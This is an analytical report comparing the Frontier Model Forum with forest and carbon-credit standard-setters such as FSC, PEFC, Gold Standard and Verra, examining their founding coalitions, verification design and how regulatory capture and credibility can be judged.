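# Frontier AI industry bodies and sustainability standard-setters compared: founders, design and credibility

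## The bodies compared and how voluntary standards work

A voluntary standard is a set of requirements that an organisation chooses to meet without being legally obliged to. Private bodies have written such standards for forests since the 1990s and, since the early 2000s, for carbon credits, the certificates that companies buy to set against their own emissions. In 2023 four companies that build highly capable AI systems set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Press reports in September 2026 described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for another, which would make and enforce rules for its members. The forest and carbon bodies have operated for decades, and their record offers some evidence on which parts of a body's design matter.

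Of the four older bodies, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) deal with forests, and Gold Standard and Verra deal with carbon projects. NGOs are usually credited with starting FSC and Gold Standard, and industry with starting PEFC and Verra. All four are standard-setters, meaning they write and own a standard and leave most of the checking to auditors.

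### A load of timber

FSC writes the rules for running the forests that supply wood for products with its label, such as a bookshelf. In the mid-1990s the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks, listed these rules, starting with respect for national and international law, documented long-term rights to the land, and the rights of indigenous peoples to use it. The forest's owner hires an auditing firm, called a certification body, to check the forest against the rules; FSC's own staff do not inspect it. Certification is the firm's written finding that the forest meets the rules, issued as a certificate.

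A forest certificate covers timber only until it leaves the forest. The logs then go to a sawmill, a wholesaler and a furniture factory, and any of these firms could mix in wood from elsewhere. Each therefore needs its own certificate for the chain of custody, the tracking of timber from forest to shop. *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes* (2025), from UK government statisticians, states that auditors must assess both the forest and the chain of custody before anyone can sell the product as certified sustainable. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,678 forest certificates and 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates in force, or about forty chain-of-custody certificates for each forest certificate.

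Auditors also need oversight, because the forest owner picks the auditing firm and a strict firm may lose clients. Accreditation bodies provide this oversight by giving firms permission to certify, which they can withdraw. Assurance Services International does this for FSC. On its *Governance* page, FSC claims to be the only forest scheme with a built-in accreditation programme. PEFC relies on national accreditation bodies, which also oversee auditors in many other industries. Forest auditors were working before FSC existed. When the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the young FSC, four major forest certifiers were already operating, and FSC was discussing accreditation with all of them.

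An auditor who looks at one firm at a time would struggle to notice if a certified factory bought ten loads of certified wood and sold twenty as certified. So FSC runs transaction checks, in which investigators compare sellers' records with buyers' records along a whole supply chain. FSC reported that in 2025 it used these checks on several high-risk chains, continued a separate programme to keep Russian timber out of the system, and launched FSC Trace, a platform for recording verified transactions. That October, FSC's members voted to evaluate a digital system for all certificate holders and to outline how one might be introduced, but they did not make such tracking compulsory.

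### A carbon project

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate that stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, avoided or removed. The buyer gets no physical product, only the claim that this happened, so nearly all of the credit's value depends on the checking of that claim.

The conservation group FUNDAECO launched the Conservation Coast project in Guatemala in 2012, and 60 communities take part, according to Verra's *July 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Participating landowners earn income from the sale of credits. Marco Cerezo, a conservationist who had struggled for years to protect these forests, recalled in Verra's history of its carbon standard that small donations were never enough and that foreign aid dried up after the peace accords of the 1990s.

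Verra's *Program Overview* describes how a project like this one gets credits. Verra approves methodologies, each a detailed procedure for calculating the effect of one type of project. The project's developer picks a methodology and writes a plan. The public can comment on the plan, and an independent auditing firm validates it. After the project has run for a while, the developer measures the results, an auditor verifies them, and Verra's staff review the work. Verra then issues the credits into a public registry, which tracks each one until a buyer retires it. Retirement takes a credit out of circulation so that nobody can use the same tonne twice.

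Carbon auditors need accreditation, just as forest auditors do. The two carbon bodies differ on whether the same firm can validate a project's plan and verify its results. Verra allows this, according to the Offset Guide's *Verra's Verified Carbon Standard* page. Gold Standard forbids it except for small projects, according to the guide's *Gold Standard* page.

How many credits should a project get? The answer depends on its baseline, the emissions that people would expect without the project. In simplified form:

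credits = baseline emissions − emissions with the project − deductions

The deductions cover such things as logging that the project displaces to nearby areas. Suppose a hypothetical forest project has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes, actual emissions of 40,000 tonnes and no deductions. It earns 60,000 credits. If emissions without the project would have been only 70,000 tonnes, the project saved 30,000 tonnes, and half of the credits represent no actual saving. This is called over-crediting. An auditor can count stumps to check how much was logged, but cannot observe how much would have been logged without the project.

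Baselines are therefore models. According to Verra's history, the forest scientist Sandra Brown and her colleagues developed an early method that mapped where a region had lost trees, added the causes (charcoal making, slash-and-burn farming, illegal logging), and then estimated the risk to nearby forest on the same kind of land under the same threats. They advised repeating the assessment every ten years. Ken Newcombe, who sat on the steering committee for Verra's standard, was at first less enthusiastic about forest-protection credits than many colleagues because, at the World Bank, he had seen governments manipulate their baselines.

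Additionality is the question of whether a project needed the money from credits to go ahead. WWF's *The Gold Standard* (2003) sets out a test for it. WWF was then writing extra rules for the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty that let rich countries count emission cuts from projects in poorer ones. A developer had to show that the project would not have occurred without the CDM, and that it would result in lower emissions than would have occurred without the project (the baseline). To meet the first requirement, the developer must not have announced earlier that the project would go ahead without the CDM, unless it had since cancelled the project. It also had to show that credits helped the project overcome at least one financial, political, institutional, technological or economic barrier. Where two baseline figures or methods were both credible,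 the developer had to use the one that gave the lower baseline, and so fewer credits.

Additionality is logically a special case of the baseline, which is the emissions expected without credit money. If a wind farm would have been built without that money, the baseline already accounts for it, and the project should receive no credits. Assessing the two separately is still useful because additionality depends on evidence from business plans and finance, while the baseline depends on physical measurements and forecasts.

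Forest credits have a further problem, because trees that are standing when the auditor visits may burn ten years later, long after the buyer has retired the credit. Verra therefore requires each forest project to put some of its credits into a shared reserve, called a buffer pool. Riskier sites contribute more. When trees already counted toward credits are lost, Verra cancels credits from the reserve.

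### The four older bodies today

FSC held its founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993, with 130 delegates from 26 countries, according to FSC Africa's *History of FSC*. Its products are the forest certificate, the chain-of-custody certificate and the label based on them. According to its 2025 report, certified forest covered 171.4 million hectares, 7.4 per cent more than a year earlier. FSC says it has more than 1,200 members, who make the big decisions at a General Assembly every three years. At the October 2025 assembly in Panama City, they debated 49 motions, voted on 36 and passed 16. An elected board directs the organisation between assemblies.

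PEFC dates from 1999, according to Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area*. It endorses certification systems that countries develop themselves, and PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025) lists 49 countries with an endorsed system. PEFC is larger than FSC by forest area. At the end of 2025, PEFC (2026) counted 296.0 million hectares, more than half of it in North America. Almost half of the world total came under one member system, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in Canada and the United States. FSC reaches more factories, with about five times PEFC's 13,977 chain-of-custody certificates. Adding the two schemes' areas together would overstate the certified total, because some forests, including many British woodlands, hold both certificates.

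The best founding year for Gold Standard is 2003, which the organisation itself uses, though other sources give 2002 or 2006. Work on the standard began in 2002, and according to Verra's history, WWF led the effort. WWF's own paper from July 2003 records that an advisory board first met in November 2002 and agreed the finished standard in May 2003. The 2006 date, given in CAGI's Geneva directory entry *The Gold Standard Foundation*, refers to the legal body. Moneyhouse's copy of the Swiss trade register, on its page *The Gold Standard Foundation*, dates the foundation's entry to 3 October 2006. That year, Gold Standard also began to credit projects for the voluntary market as well as the CDM.

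Gold Standard issues carbon credits for projects that must also benefit the people who live nearby. Its *Annual Report 2025* records a portfolio of 4,464 projects, with 81 million credits issued in the year and 37 million retired. Community services made up 64 per cent of the portfolio in 2024. A technical committee approves projects and methodologies for voluntary credits and updates the rules, while major rule changes can go to the NGOs that support the standard.

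Verra's founding date also depends on what counts as founding. Verra's *VCS Turns 10* traces the idea to notes on paper in 2005, the association to Switzerland in 2007, and the first two permanent staff to 2008. The first version of the standard came out in March 2006. The legal body dates from 2007, which is also the founding year Verra gives today. Its rules were first called the Voluntary Carbon Standard and are now the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS). Verra is by far the biggest issuer of voluntary credits, with about 1.3 billion issued since the start from 2,579 projects in 132 countries, according to *Verra Wins ICVCM Approval for VCS Version 5* (2026), a trade press report from September. Verra's board approves substantial changes to the standard and makes the final decision on appeals. The current text, Version 5, dates from December 2025, and Verra will require new projects to use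 it from January 2027.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. The FMF announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining, and these six companies are still its members. "Frontier AI" loosely means the most advanced general-purpose models of the day. To decide who may join, the FMF defines a frontier model more exactly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on a range of conventional benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities.

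Under the FMF's definition, a model released today can trail its best rival and still qualify as frontier, as long as it beats everything that was in wide use a year ago. The FMF chose this wording to let in more companies with something to contribute. The definition sets no fixed level of capability, so a model stops qualifying once a better one has been in wide use for a year, however powerful or risky the older model remains.

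The FMF has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security, to advance the science of that field, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Its main concern is large-scale harm from AI, such as through help with biological or chemical weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its work has consisted of technical reports, research grants and an information-sharing agreement among members. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor extracts a model's outputs to build a rival system, in breach of the model's terms of service.

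None of the three mandates involves certifying a model or approving an auditor. The closest thing to a check comes when a company applies to join. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. Meeting these requirements gets a company membership but produces no finding about any particular model.

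Unlike the other four bodies, the FMF has no label or credit that buyers can ask for. A furniture chain can insist on certified wood, and an airline can buy carbon credits from one programme and refuse another's, but a hospital choosing an AI system cannot ask for an FMF certificate because none exists. The FMF issues guidance, and each developer decides what to do with it in its own safety framework, the document that states which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. So far the FMF has worked on rules, but not on auditing, accreditation or buyer requirements.

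| Body | Year | Founders | Product | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | 1993 | Environmental groups, businesses and community leaders | Forest and chain-of-custody certificates; label | Certification bodies, overseen by Assurance Services International |
| PEFC | 1999 | European forest owners and industry groups | Endorsement of national systems; certificates and label | Certification bodies, overseen by national accreditation bodies |
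| Gold Standard | 2003 (foundation registered 2006) | WWF with other NGOs | Carbon credits | Accredited auditors; its technical committee approves projects |
| Verra | 2007 (first standard 2006) | The Climate Group, a climate non-profit, with business associations and the World Economic Forum | Carbon credits | Accredited auditors and Verra staff |
| FMF | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Guidance, research and information sharing | No outside auditor; the FMF reviews a company's evidence when it applies to join |

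## What capture and credibility mean, and how each can be observed

Critics usually predict that these bodies will fail through capture, which is a lasting shift in a body's rules, or in how it applies them, towards the interests of those it regulates and away from its stated purpose. Supporters hope the bodies will succeed by earning credibility, which is outsiders' justified belief that a body's claims about compliance are true.

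### A test for capture

Most research on capture concerns government agencies. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, dozens of writers blamed captured regulators, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that few of them had solid evidence. They proposed that anyone who alleges capture should do the following:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.
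2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Hardly any allegation of capture passes. The best American candidate they could find was the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. Even there, they think proof of the industry's role is still lacking.

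The standard of proof for capture is high because weaker evidence has misled people. Nearly every rule makes someone richer, so the existence of winners does not prove capture. In the *Conclusion* to the same book, Moss and Carpenter recount the case of the Federal Radio Commission, which in 1927 refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars commonly attribute this to quiet influence from existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. When Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record, they found no evidence of improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal, since it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

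A motive is also weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

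The test needs some adapting for private bodies. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, an online publication, that one can infer the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. A private standard-setter has no statute, so its stated purpose has to serve instead. Du, in *Clearing the fog*, gives FSC's purpose as promoting forest management that is environmentally appropriate, socially beneficial and economically viable. That leaves much more room for argument than a carbon programme's promise that each credit stands for one tonne. Engstrom (2013) warns that people can present virtually any policy as being in the public interest, which is a good reason to decide what that means before looking at a dispute.

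Intent is harder to observe. The economist John Kay argues that the most common form of capture is honest. Regulators depend on firms for information, the people who run those firms are often likeable and sincere, and members of the public rarely get in touch. A regulator in this position may come to think as the industry does without anyone trying to corrupt it. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if firms set out to shape the regulator's thinking for their own benefit and at the public's expense. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think false accusations are the more common mistake.

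Requiring evidence that firms knew a change was harmful may be right for US agencies, which must generally publish draft rules and take comments on them. A private board can decide behind closed doors, and what its member firms knew or wanted may never come out. For private bodies, it seems more sensible to ask for evidence that firms pushed for a change, without requiring evidence of what they knew. But a definition that doesn't require firms to have succeeded would be too broad. Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024) define capture as a "quest by vested interests to exercise excessive influence", which would cover lobbying that failed completely.

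### Degrees and directions

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rules than without them, and strong if it would do better to scrap or replace them. In simplified form:

net benefit = benefits of the rules − costs of the rules − loss from capture

Suppose a set of rules brings benefits of 100 and costs 40. Capture is weak if it causes a loss of 30, because the public is still 30 better off than with no rules, and strong if it causes a loss of 70, which leaves the public 10 worse off. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare among US agencies.

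"Without the rules" is less clear for a voluntary standard, because a government might have passed a law if the standard had not existed. If that law would have been worth 50 to the public, a weakly captured standard worth 30 leaves the public 20 worse off. Olney saw this advantage for the railroads when he described the commission as a sort of protection against hostile legislation.

Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. Early theorists worried that established firms would seek more regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem now is corrosive capture, their term for pressure towards weaker rules and laxer enforcement. Standard-setters are vulnerable to both kinds. Most certified firms would like cheaper audits, but a large firm may welcome expensive paperwork if its small competitors cannot afford it. Du notes that critics already accuse private standards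 of shutting out small producers in developing countries.

Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, argue that special interests or small groups of powerful firms can capture private regulation as well as public, and that this is easiest at the global level. Moss and Carpenter credit several defences with protecting American agencies, including judicial review, the press, compulsory comment periods and cost-benefit analysis by a separate government office. A global private body has only the press and whatever procedures it chooses to adopt, which helps to explain why it is easier to capture. The people its rules should protect may live in dozens of countries and be unable to afford travel, while a few large firms can easily send someone to every meeting. Capture is most likely where firms hold both the information and the seats on the body, and where outsiders learn of decisions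 too late to contest them.

### Founder control, honest error and compromise

A body can look captured when it is only doing what its founders wanted all along. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, reserves the word for the subversion of an agency by the firms it regulates, and distinguishes this from regulation that lawmakers designed from the start to serve those firms. The two are easily confused. Many people regard the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator at the time of the 2010 Gulf oil spill, as a textbook captured agency. According to Moss and Carpenter, Christopher Carrigan's study found that special interests did pressure it, but that some of the pro-industry influence came from voters and from the legislators who had given it potentially incompatible aims.

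Firms can capture a body they founded if it has a public purpose. PEFC's purpose is sustainable forestry and the FMF's is AI safety, and the rules or guidance of either body could drift away from its purpose. If a body's stated purpose is to serve its members, they cannot capture it, because there is nothing to subvert. A few powerful members could also shape the rules to disadvantage smaller ones.

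Rules that were lenient from the start don't count as capture, because nothing has shifted. If an NGO-founded scheme starts strict and loosens, its critics can point to the change. An industry-founded scheme that was always lenient has no such change, so a count of capture cases would make it look better than it is. A comparison of the bodies should therefore consider how strict their rules are as well as how those rules have changed.

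Honest error can also look like capture. Some carbon baselines are bound to be wrong, and even random errors can produce a one-sided surplus of credits without any lobbying, because developers pick the methodology and have every reason to pick the one that gives them the most credits. The body's response to a demonstrated error is better evidence than the surplus, since a body that made an honest mistake should correct it, while a captured body has reasons to stall.

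Compromise can also look like capture. FSC gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic members, and its purpose includes economic viability, so its rules should sometimes favour timber companies. A long run of votes that all go the companies' way despite other members' objections is therefore better evidence of capture than a single vote, which is very little evidence.

### Two invented cases

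Suppose a forest scheme promises to protect rivers and bans logging within 30 metres of any stream. Its largest certified companies write to the board, threatening to leave for a rival scheme unless the board cuts the distance to 10 metres. The board agrees, although the scheme's scientists advise that 10 metres will not protect the water. Over the next two years, the board gives way to similar letters about pesticides and clear-cutting, again against the scientists' advice. This is capture, because the scheme's purpose was on record, its rules repeatedly moved away from that purpose, and the letters show who pushed for the changes. It could still be weak capture if these companies would have logged up to the bank without a standard.

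Suppose that an association of AI developers recommends eight weeks of safety testing before a release, and a year later reduces this to four. Its members explain that automated tools can now run the same tests in half the time, but they would also all profit from releasing sooner. That motive alone does not show capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the novelist P. D. James on this point: every death is suspicious "if one looked only at motive". Four weeks of faster testing might find as many dangers as eight weeks of the old kind, in which case the guidance has not moved away from its purpose.

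The fact that the members supplied the evidence also proves little. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can influence a regulator in two ways. One only wins favours, while the other also produces information that improves the rules. To settle the case, someone outside the association would have to run both versions of the tests on the same models and compare the results. Dates would also help, because the members' explanation would look much worse if they had asked for four weeks before the faster tools existed.

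### Credibility, legitimacy and effectiveness

A body is credible when people believe its claims and have good reason to. A scheme with a famous logo can be widely believed even though its auditors are careless, and a careful scheme can lack credibility because nobody has heard of it. An opinion poll can therefore measure only whether people believe a body's claims, which is one part of credibility.

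Legitimacy is the accepted right to set rules. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish a normative sense, in which an institution has the right to rule, from a sociological sense, in which people widely believe that it does. Researchers can observe only the belief. Effectiveness is real-world change that would not have happened without the body.

The FSC shows that a certification scheme can be widely accepted while its effects remain in doubt. Du reports wide recognition that states and consumers internationally accept FSC certification, but adds that the evidence on whether private standards further sustainable development remains heavily contested. Schepers (2009), in *Challenges to Legitimacy at the Forest Stewardship Council*, reports that observers saw the FSC as the strongest scheme available, but that it had certified more forest in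 developed countries than in developing ones, which raised questions about its ability to promote biodiversity. A certificate can also be accurate but change nothing in a forest that already met every FSC rule before the audit.

A carbon credit is a claim about a project's effect, so it is false if the project had none. A forest certificate, by contrast, is a claim about compliance.

AI developers' promises are closer to the forest certificate. A company could truthfully report that it followed every step of its own safety framework, and its safeguards could still fail. The FMF certifies nothing, so it makes no such claim for outsiders to judge.

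### Signs that an outsider can observe

| Sign | Bears on | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body loosens a rule after industry pressure | Capture | Firms acted, and the rule moved their way | That the change was bad; the old rule may have been pointless |
| The body never uses its sanctions | Capture, credibility | Threats of punishment are untested | That breaches went unpunished; there may have been few |
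| NGOs leave | Legitimacy | People who saw the body from inside no longer accept it | Capture; they may have lost a fair vote or changed strategy |
| Governments and large buyers rely on the standard | Legitimacy | Powerful outsiders accept the body | That its certificates are true |
| Independent measurements contradict certificates | Credibility | Some claims are false | Why they are false |
| Certified sites do better than similar uncertified ones | Effectiveness | The standard may be working | That it caused the difference; better-run firms may be likelier to apply |

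Some of these signs are much more informative in pairs. Unused sanctions may reflect widespread good behaviour, but not if independent investigators also find serious breaches. Changes in enforcement may also have causes outside the industry. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety in which Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that changes in political leadership and public attention shaped enforcement, beyond the industry's own influence.

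NGOs have left FSC, but such departures are ambiguous evidence about a scheme's credibility because NGOs want different things. One that opposes all logging in old forests may leave a scheme that is doing what it promised. An NGO staying is no more reliable as evidence, since one that helped found a scheme has its own reputation tied to it and may stay too long.

Independent measurement gives the most direct evidence on credibility, provided that it measures what the certificate claims. A satellite can detect that trees have gone from a certified forest, but FSC's rules allow logging, so missing trees alone do not show that the certificate is wrong. Carbon credits are easier to check because researchers can build their own baseline and count the credits again, as several teams have done. Their baselines are also estimates, so a gap between the two counts does not show which is wrong. If several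 teams use different data and all find a gap in the same direction, researcher error becomes an unlikely explanation. That would still not show whether the programme made a mistake or gave in to developers. The evidence for that is in its records, which can show who proposed the method, who objected, and how long the programme kept issuing credits under it after the first warnings.

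## Founding coalition: who set up each body and on what terms

A body's founding coalition, the group of organisations that set it up and wrote its first rules, may differ from its present members and from those who can now pass or block its decisions. The FMF had four founders and has six members. PEFC began with 12 organisations and had 81 members by 2019. NGOs founded Gold Standard, and NGO supporters must still fill at least half of its board, which leaves up to half for others. The label "industry-founded" or "NGO-founded" may therefore be a poor guide to who runs a body today.

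### The governance triangle

*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) offers a way to compare such bodies, using a triangle with states, firms and NGOs at its corners. Each scheme is a point on the triangle, and the larger a group's share in governing the scheme, the closer the point lies to that group's corner. The triangle has seven zones. One group dominates in each corner zone, two groups share control in each zone along the sides, and all three share it in the middle. The Kimberley Process, which tries to keep conflict diamonds out of trade, belongs in the middle.

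Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation through Transnational New Governance*, placed 51 schemes this way. They put FSC in the zone shared by NGOs and firms, and PEFC in the firms' corner with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, the North American scheme that is now part of PEFC.

Their labels are broader than they sound. "Firms" are the businesses whose conduct a scheme regulates, directly or through their suppliers. Small-scale farmers count as firms, as does a family with twenty hectares of spruce. "NGOs" are all other private actors, including trade unions, student groups and socially responsible investors, so a pension fund can count as an NGO.

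Abbott and Snidal call their placements approximate, partly because a group's role varies across a scheme's activities and over time. The triangle also shows who governs a scheme, which may differ from who founded it. A body's position today can therefore differ from its position in its first year.

### The forest bodies

Both forest schemes exist because governments could not agree on a binding international forest convention. Bernstein and Cashore's *Non-state Global Governance* describes repeated failed attempts, after which even prominent NGOs withdrew their support, fearing that a treaty might be worse than none. Environmental and social groups, together with some timber traders, set up FSC in 1993. Companies took part from the start, but alongside groups that wanted to change how companies logged.

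PEFC, originally Pan-European Forest Certification, was founded on 30 June 1999. According to PEFC's *From 12 to 81* (2019), its 12 founding organisations represented forest owners in Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. PEFC (2019) says the founders objected that certification suited large owners and that millions of small, family and community owners could not afford it. FSC was the main international scheme at the time, so this was in effect a complaint about FSC, and PEFC became its rival.

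The complaint is plausible, because much of the cost of an audit does not depend on the size of the forest, so a small owner pays more per hectare. But a scheme can become cheaper by simplifying the paperwork or by asking less of the forest, and at PEFC the people who would save money chose the method. PEFC fits a wider pattern that Abbott (2012) describes in *Engaging the public and the private in global sustainability governance*. Businesses have "go-it-alone power", meaning the money, expertise and authority over their own operations to launch a scheme without anyone else, and they can use it to answer a strict standard with a more moderate one. Judging whether PEFC's rules were weaker than FSC's requires comparing the rules and their results, because the founding alone does not show it.

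PEFC's founders also made their own consent a requirement of its structure. Each national member develops and runs its country's certification system and must have the support of that country's forest owners. Soon after the founding, PEFC created a category of extraordinary members for European associations from the paper, woodworking and timber trade industries. These associations joined early but were not among the 12 founders.

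### Gold Standard and the FMF

Gold Standard and the FMF each began with a few like-minded organisations, but the two coalitions had opposite interests in how strict to be. WWF led the work on Gold Standard, with two smaller non-profits, HELIO International and SouthSouthNorth. According to the Offset Guide, they launched the standard after two years of consultation with governments, NGOs and private-sector specialists from more than 40 countries. They started from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the UN scheme under the Kyoto treaty.

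The FMF's founders announced the body first and planned to consult afterwards. In their launch statement of 26 July 2023, the four companies promised to talk to civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" about the forum's design, and to set up an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds (Anthropic, 2023). The founding companies would settle the charter, governance and funding. The FMF was not issuing a standard that anyone would have to meet, which makes the contrast with Gold Standard less stark.

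Some outsiders already worried on launch day that the companies would have too much influence over policy. Fagan, whom Confino (2023) interviewed for Fortune, argued that preventing this was the job of policymakers, not the companies. This is reasonable where a government is writing rules and the industry is one voice among several, but it offers little protection where the industry's guidance is all there is.

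The founders also decided who could join. Their launch criteria were much like those the FMF applies today, starting with the ability to build frontier models. A university, a safety charity or a hospital that buys AI systems could not qualify, however committed it was. The first definition required a frontier model to exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excluded every model on the market, including the founders' own. The present definition fixes this by comparing a model with those in wide use for at least a year. The companies that had to meet these definitions also wrote them.

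### Verra, the hard case

People usually call Verra industry-founded, and Abbott's survey gives the label some support. He lists Verra's standard among the work of business associations and Gold Standard among the work of civil society groups.

According to Verra's own history, the organisation began at the Climate Group, a non-profit UK think tank that Mark Kenber joined in 2004 after helping to set up Gold Standard. More than a dozen voluntary carbon standards were emerging, and Kenber asked environmental NGOs, academic institutions and industry groups whether they wanted common rules. They responded enthusiastically, and the project soon became too big for the Climate Group, which was small and little known. Kenber turned to the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), a trade body for companies in emissions markets, because its members were the emitters most likely to use carbon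 credits. IETA then brought in the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of large companies.

Kenber recalls that the business side feared domination by NGOs, while he feared domination by businesses "looking to feather their own nests". The steering committee's rules reflected both fears by limiting each sector to 25 per cent of the seats and requiring a two-thirds majority to pass a vote. According to Verra's history, these rules carried over to its board.

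If everyone votes, a quarter of the seats is too few to pass or block a decision, because blocking takes more than a third. The rules therefore stopped any one sector from controlling the committee. Kenber does not define a sector, so it is unclear whether they also stopped business as a whole from controlling it. According to the Offset Guide, the committee that approved the 2007 version of the standard had members from NGOs, auditors, industry associations, project developers and large credit buyers.

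- If each of these five groups was a sector, NGOs could hold at most 25 per cent of the seats. The four commercial groups would hold at least 75 per cent, which is more than two-thirds, so they could outvote the NGOs whenever they agreed with each other.
- If all the commercial groups together were one sector, business could hold at most 25 per cent and could not even block a decision.

Five separate sectors seems the more likely reading. If business were a single sector, business and NGOs together could fill only half of the committee, and the guide lists nobody who could have filled the other half. The cap and the two-thirds rule come from Kenber's memory, in a history that Verra itself published, though the guide confirms that the committee was mixed.

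According to the guide, all four organisations jointly published the first version of the standard, and the start-up funding came from the Climate Group, IETA and the World Business Council. Two of these three funders were business associations, and Abbott and Snidal placed the World Business Council in the firms' corner of their triangle. "Industry-founded" is therefore roughly right about the balance of organisations behind Verra's standard, but wrong about who started it. On the triangle, Verra's founding belongs in the zone that NGOs and firms share, closer to the firms' corner than FSC's.

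The dispute over forests casts doubt on even this placement, which assumes that NGOs want strict rules and firms want loose ones. An early 2006 draft left forests out, following the CDM. Toby Janson-Smith, who managed a separate standard for projects with community and wildlife benefits, read the draft and called Kenber in April. Kenber said forests had a chance if someone could solve the problem of trees that later burn or fall. Within weeks Janson-Smith submitted a seven-page paper by the scientist Bernhard Schlamadinger, which proposed the buffer pool that Verra now uses for forest projects. Conservation International and The Nature Conservancy, two large environmental NGOs, endorsed it. The new association's board later voted, by more than the required two-thirds, to develop rules for forests and farming.

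Conservation groups had a stake in that decision because they ran forest projects that needed money. Three Brazilian NGOs later helped write the method that the Conservation Coast project in Guatemala uses to calculate its credits. By Abbott and Snidal's definition, an NGO that sells credits under a standard is a regulated party, just as a company would be. The NGO seats on the committee were therefore a weaker check on over-crediting than the label "NGO" suggests, though this does not make the forest rules lax, and the buffer pool was a real safeguard.

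The companies that buy credits had mixed interests too. They gain from the many cheap credits that a lenient standard supplies, but a bad credit can embarrass them. *Order out of Chaos* (Green, 2013) quotes a standard-setter who said that firms buying offsets were careful because "one false step would sink them".

### Where each body belongs

Abbott and Snidal's list includes neither carbon programme and predates the FMF by more than a decade, so this report applies Abbott and Snidal's criteria to position those three bodies in the table below. The last row does the same for a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning in September 2026, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

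| Body | Founding coalition | Zone at founding | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Environmental and social groups, some timber traders | NGOs and firms | Still shared between the two |
| PEFC | 12 forest owners' organisations | Firms | Wider membership since 2008 moves it towards NGOs |
| Gold Standard | WWF, HELIO International, SouthSouthNorth | NGOs | Private-sector members sit on its technical committee |
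| Verra | Climate Group, IETA, World Economic Forum, World Business Council | NGOs and firms, near the firms' corner | A board has replaced the steering committee |
| FMF | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Firms | Two more AI developers have joined |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic (reported) | Firms | Still a plan |

None of the six bodies is near the states' corner of Abbott and Snidal's governance triangle, although the carbon bodies borrowed from states' rules. Among the triangle's 51 schemes, the FMF's closest relative is probably Responsible Care, which the chemical industry set up in 1987 after the Bhopal disaster. Abbott and Snidal saw a progression from schemes run by one group, which multiplied from the mid-1980s, to schemes run jointly by firms and NGOs. The FMF, founded thirty years after the FSC, returned to the earlier form, with firms alone in charge.

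### Do founders shape later conduct?

Founders matter to questions of capture and credibility only if their influence lasts. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Founders choose the problem that the body will work on.
2. They write its first rules.
3. They decide who may join.
4. These choices last, because the people admitted under them decide on later changes.
5. Different kinds of founder want different things, and some want stricter rules than others.

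If all five hold, knowing who founded a body should help predict how strict it will be and how easily industry can capture it.

The histories of these bodies clearly support the premise that founders choose the problem a body addresses. Small forest owners set up a scheme focused on affordability, and WWF set up one focused on the quality of carbon projects. Kenber wanted a standard at least as rigorous as the CDM but with much less bureaucracy. AI developers set up a forum to share research and practices among themselves.

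Founders have less freedom over the first rules. Green studied 30 private carbon standards and found that 79 per cent of those dealing with offsets recognised the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), either by accepting its credits or by borrowing its rules. She thinks private rule-makers did this partly to protect their users, whose credits might one day have to satisfy a government. Gold Standard and Verra both started from the CDM, and their founders' influence shows in what they changed. Green also found that 89 per cent of offset standards required third-party verification, so the type of founder can have made little difference to this rule.

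The founders' choices differ most on who may join. The Forest Stewardship Council took in environmental, social and economic interests, while the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that build frontier models. Outsiders who think the Forum's guidance is too weak cannot join and argue for something stricter.

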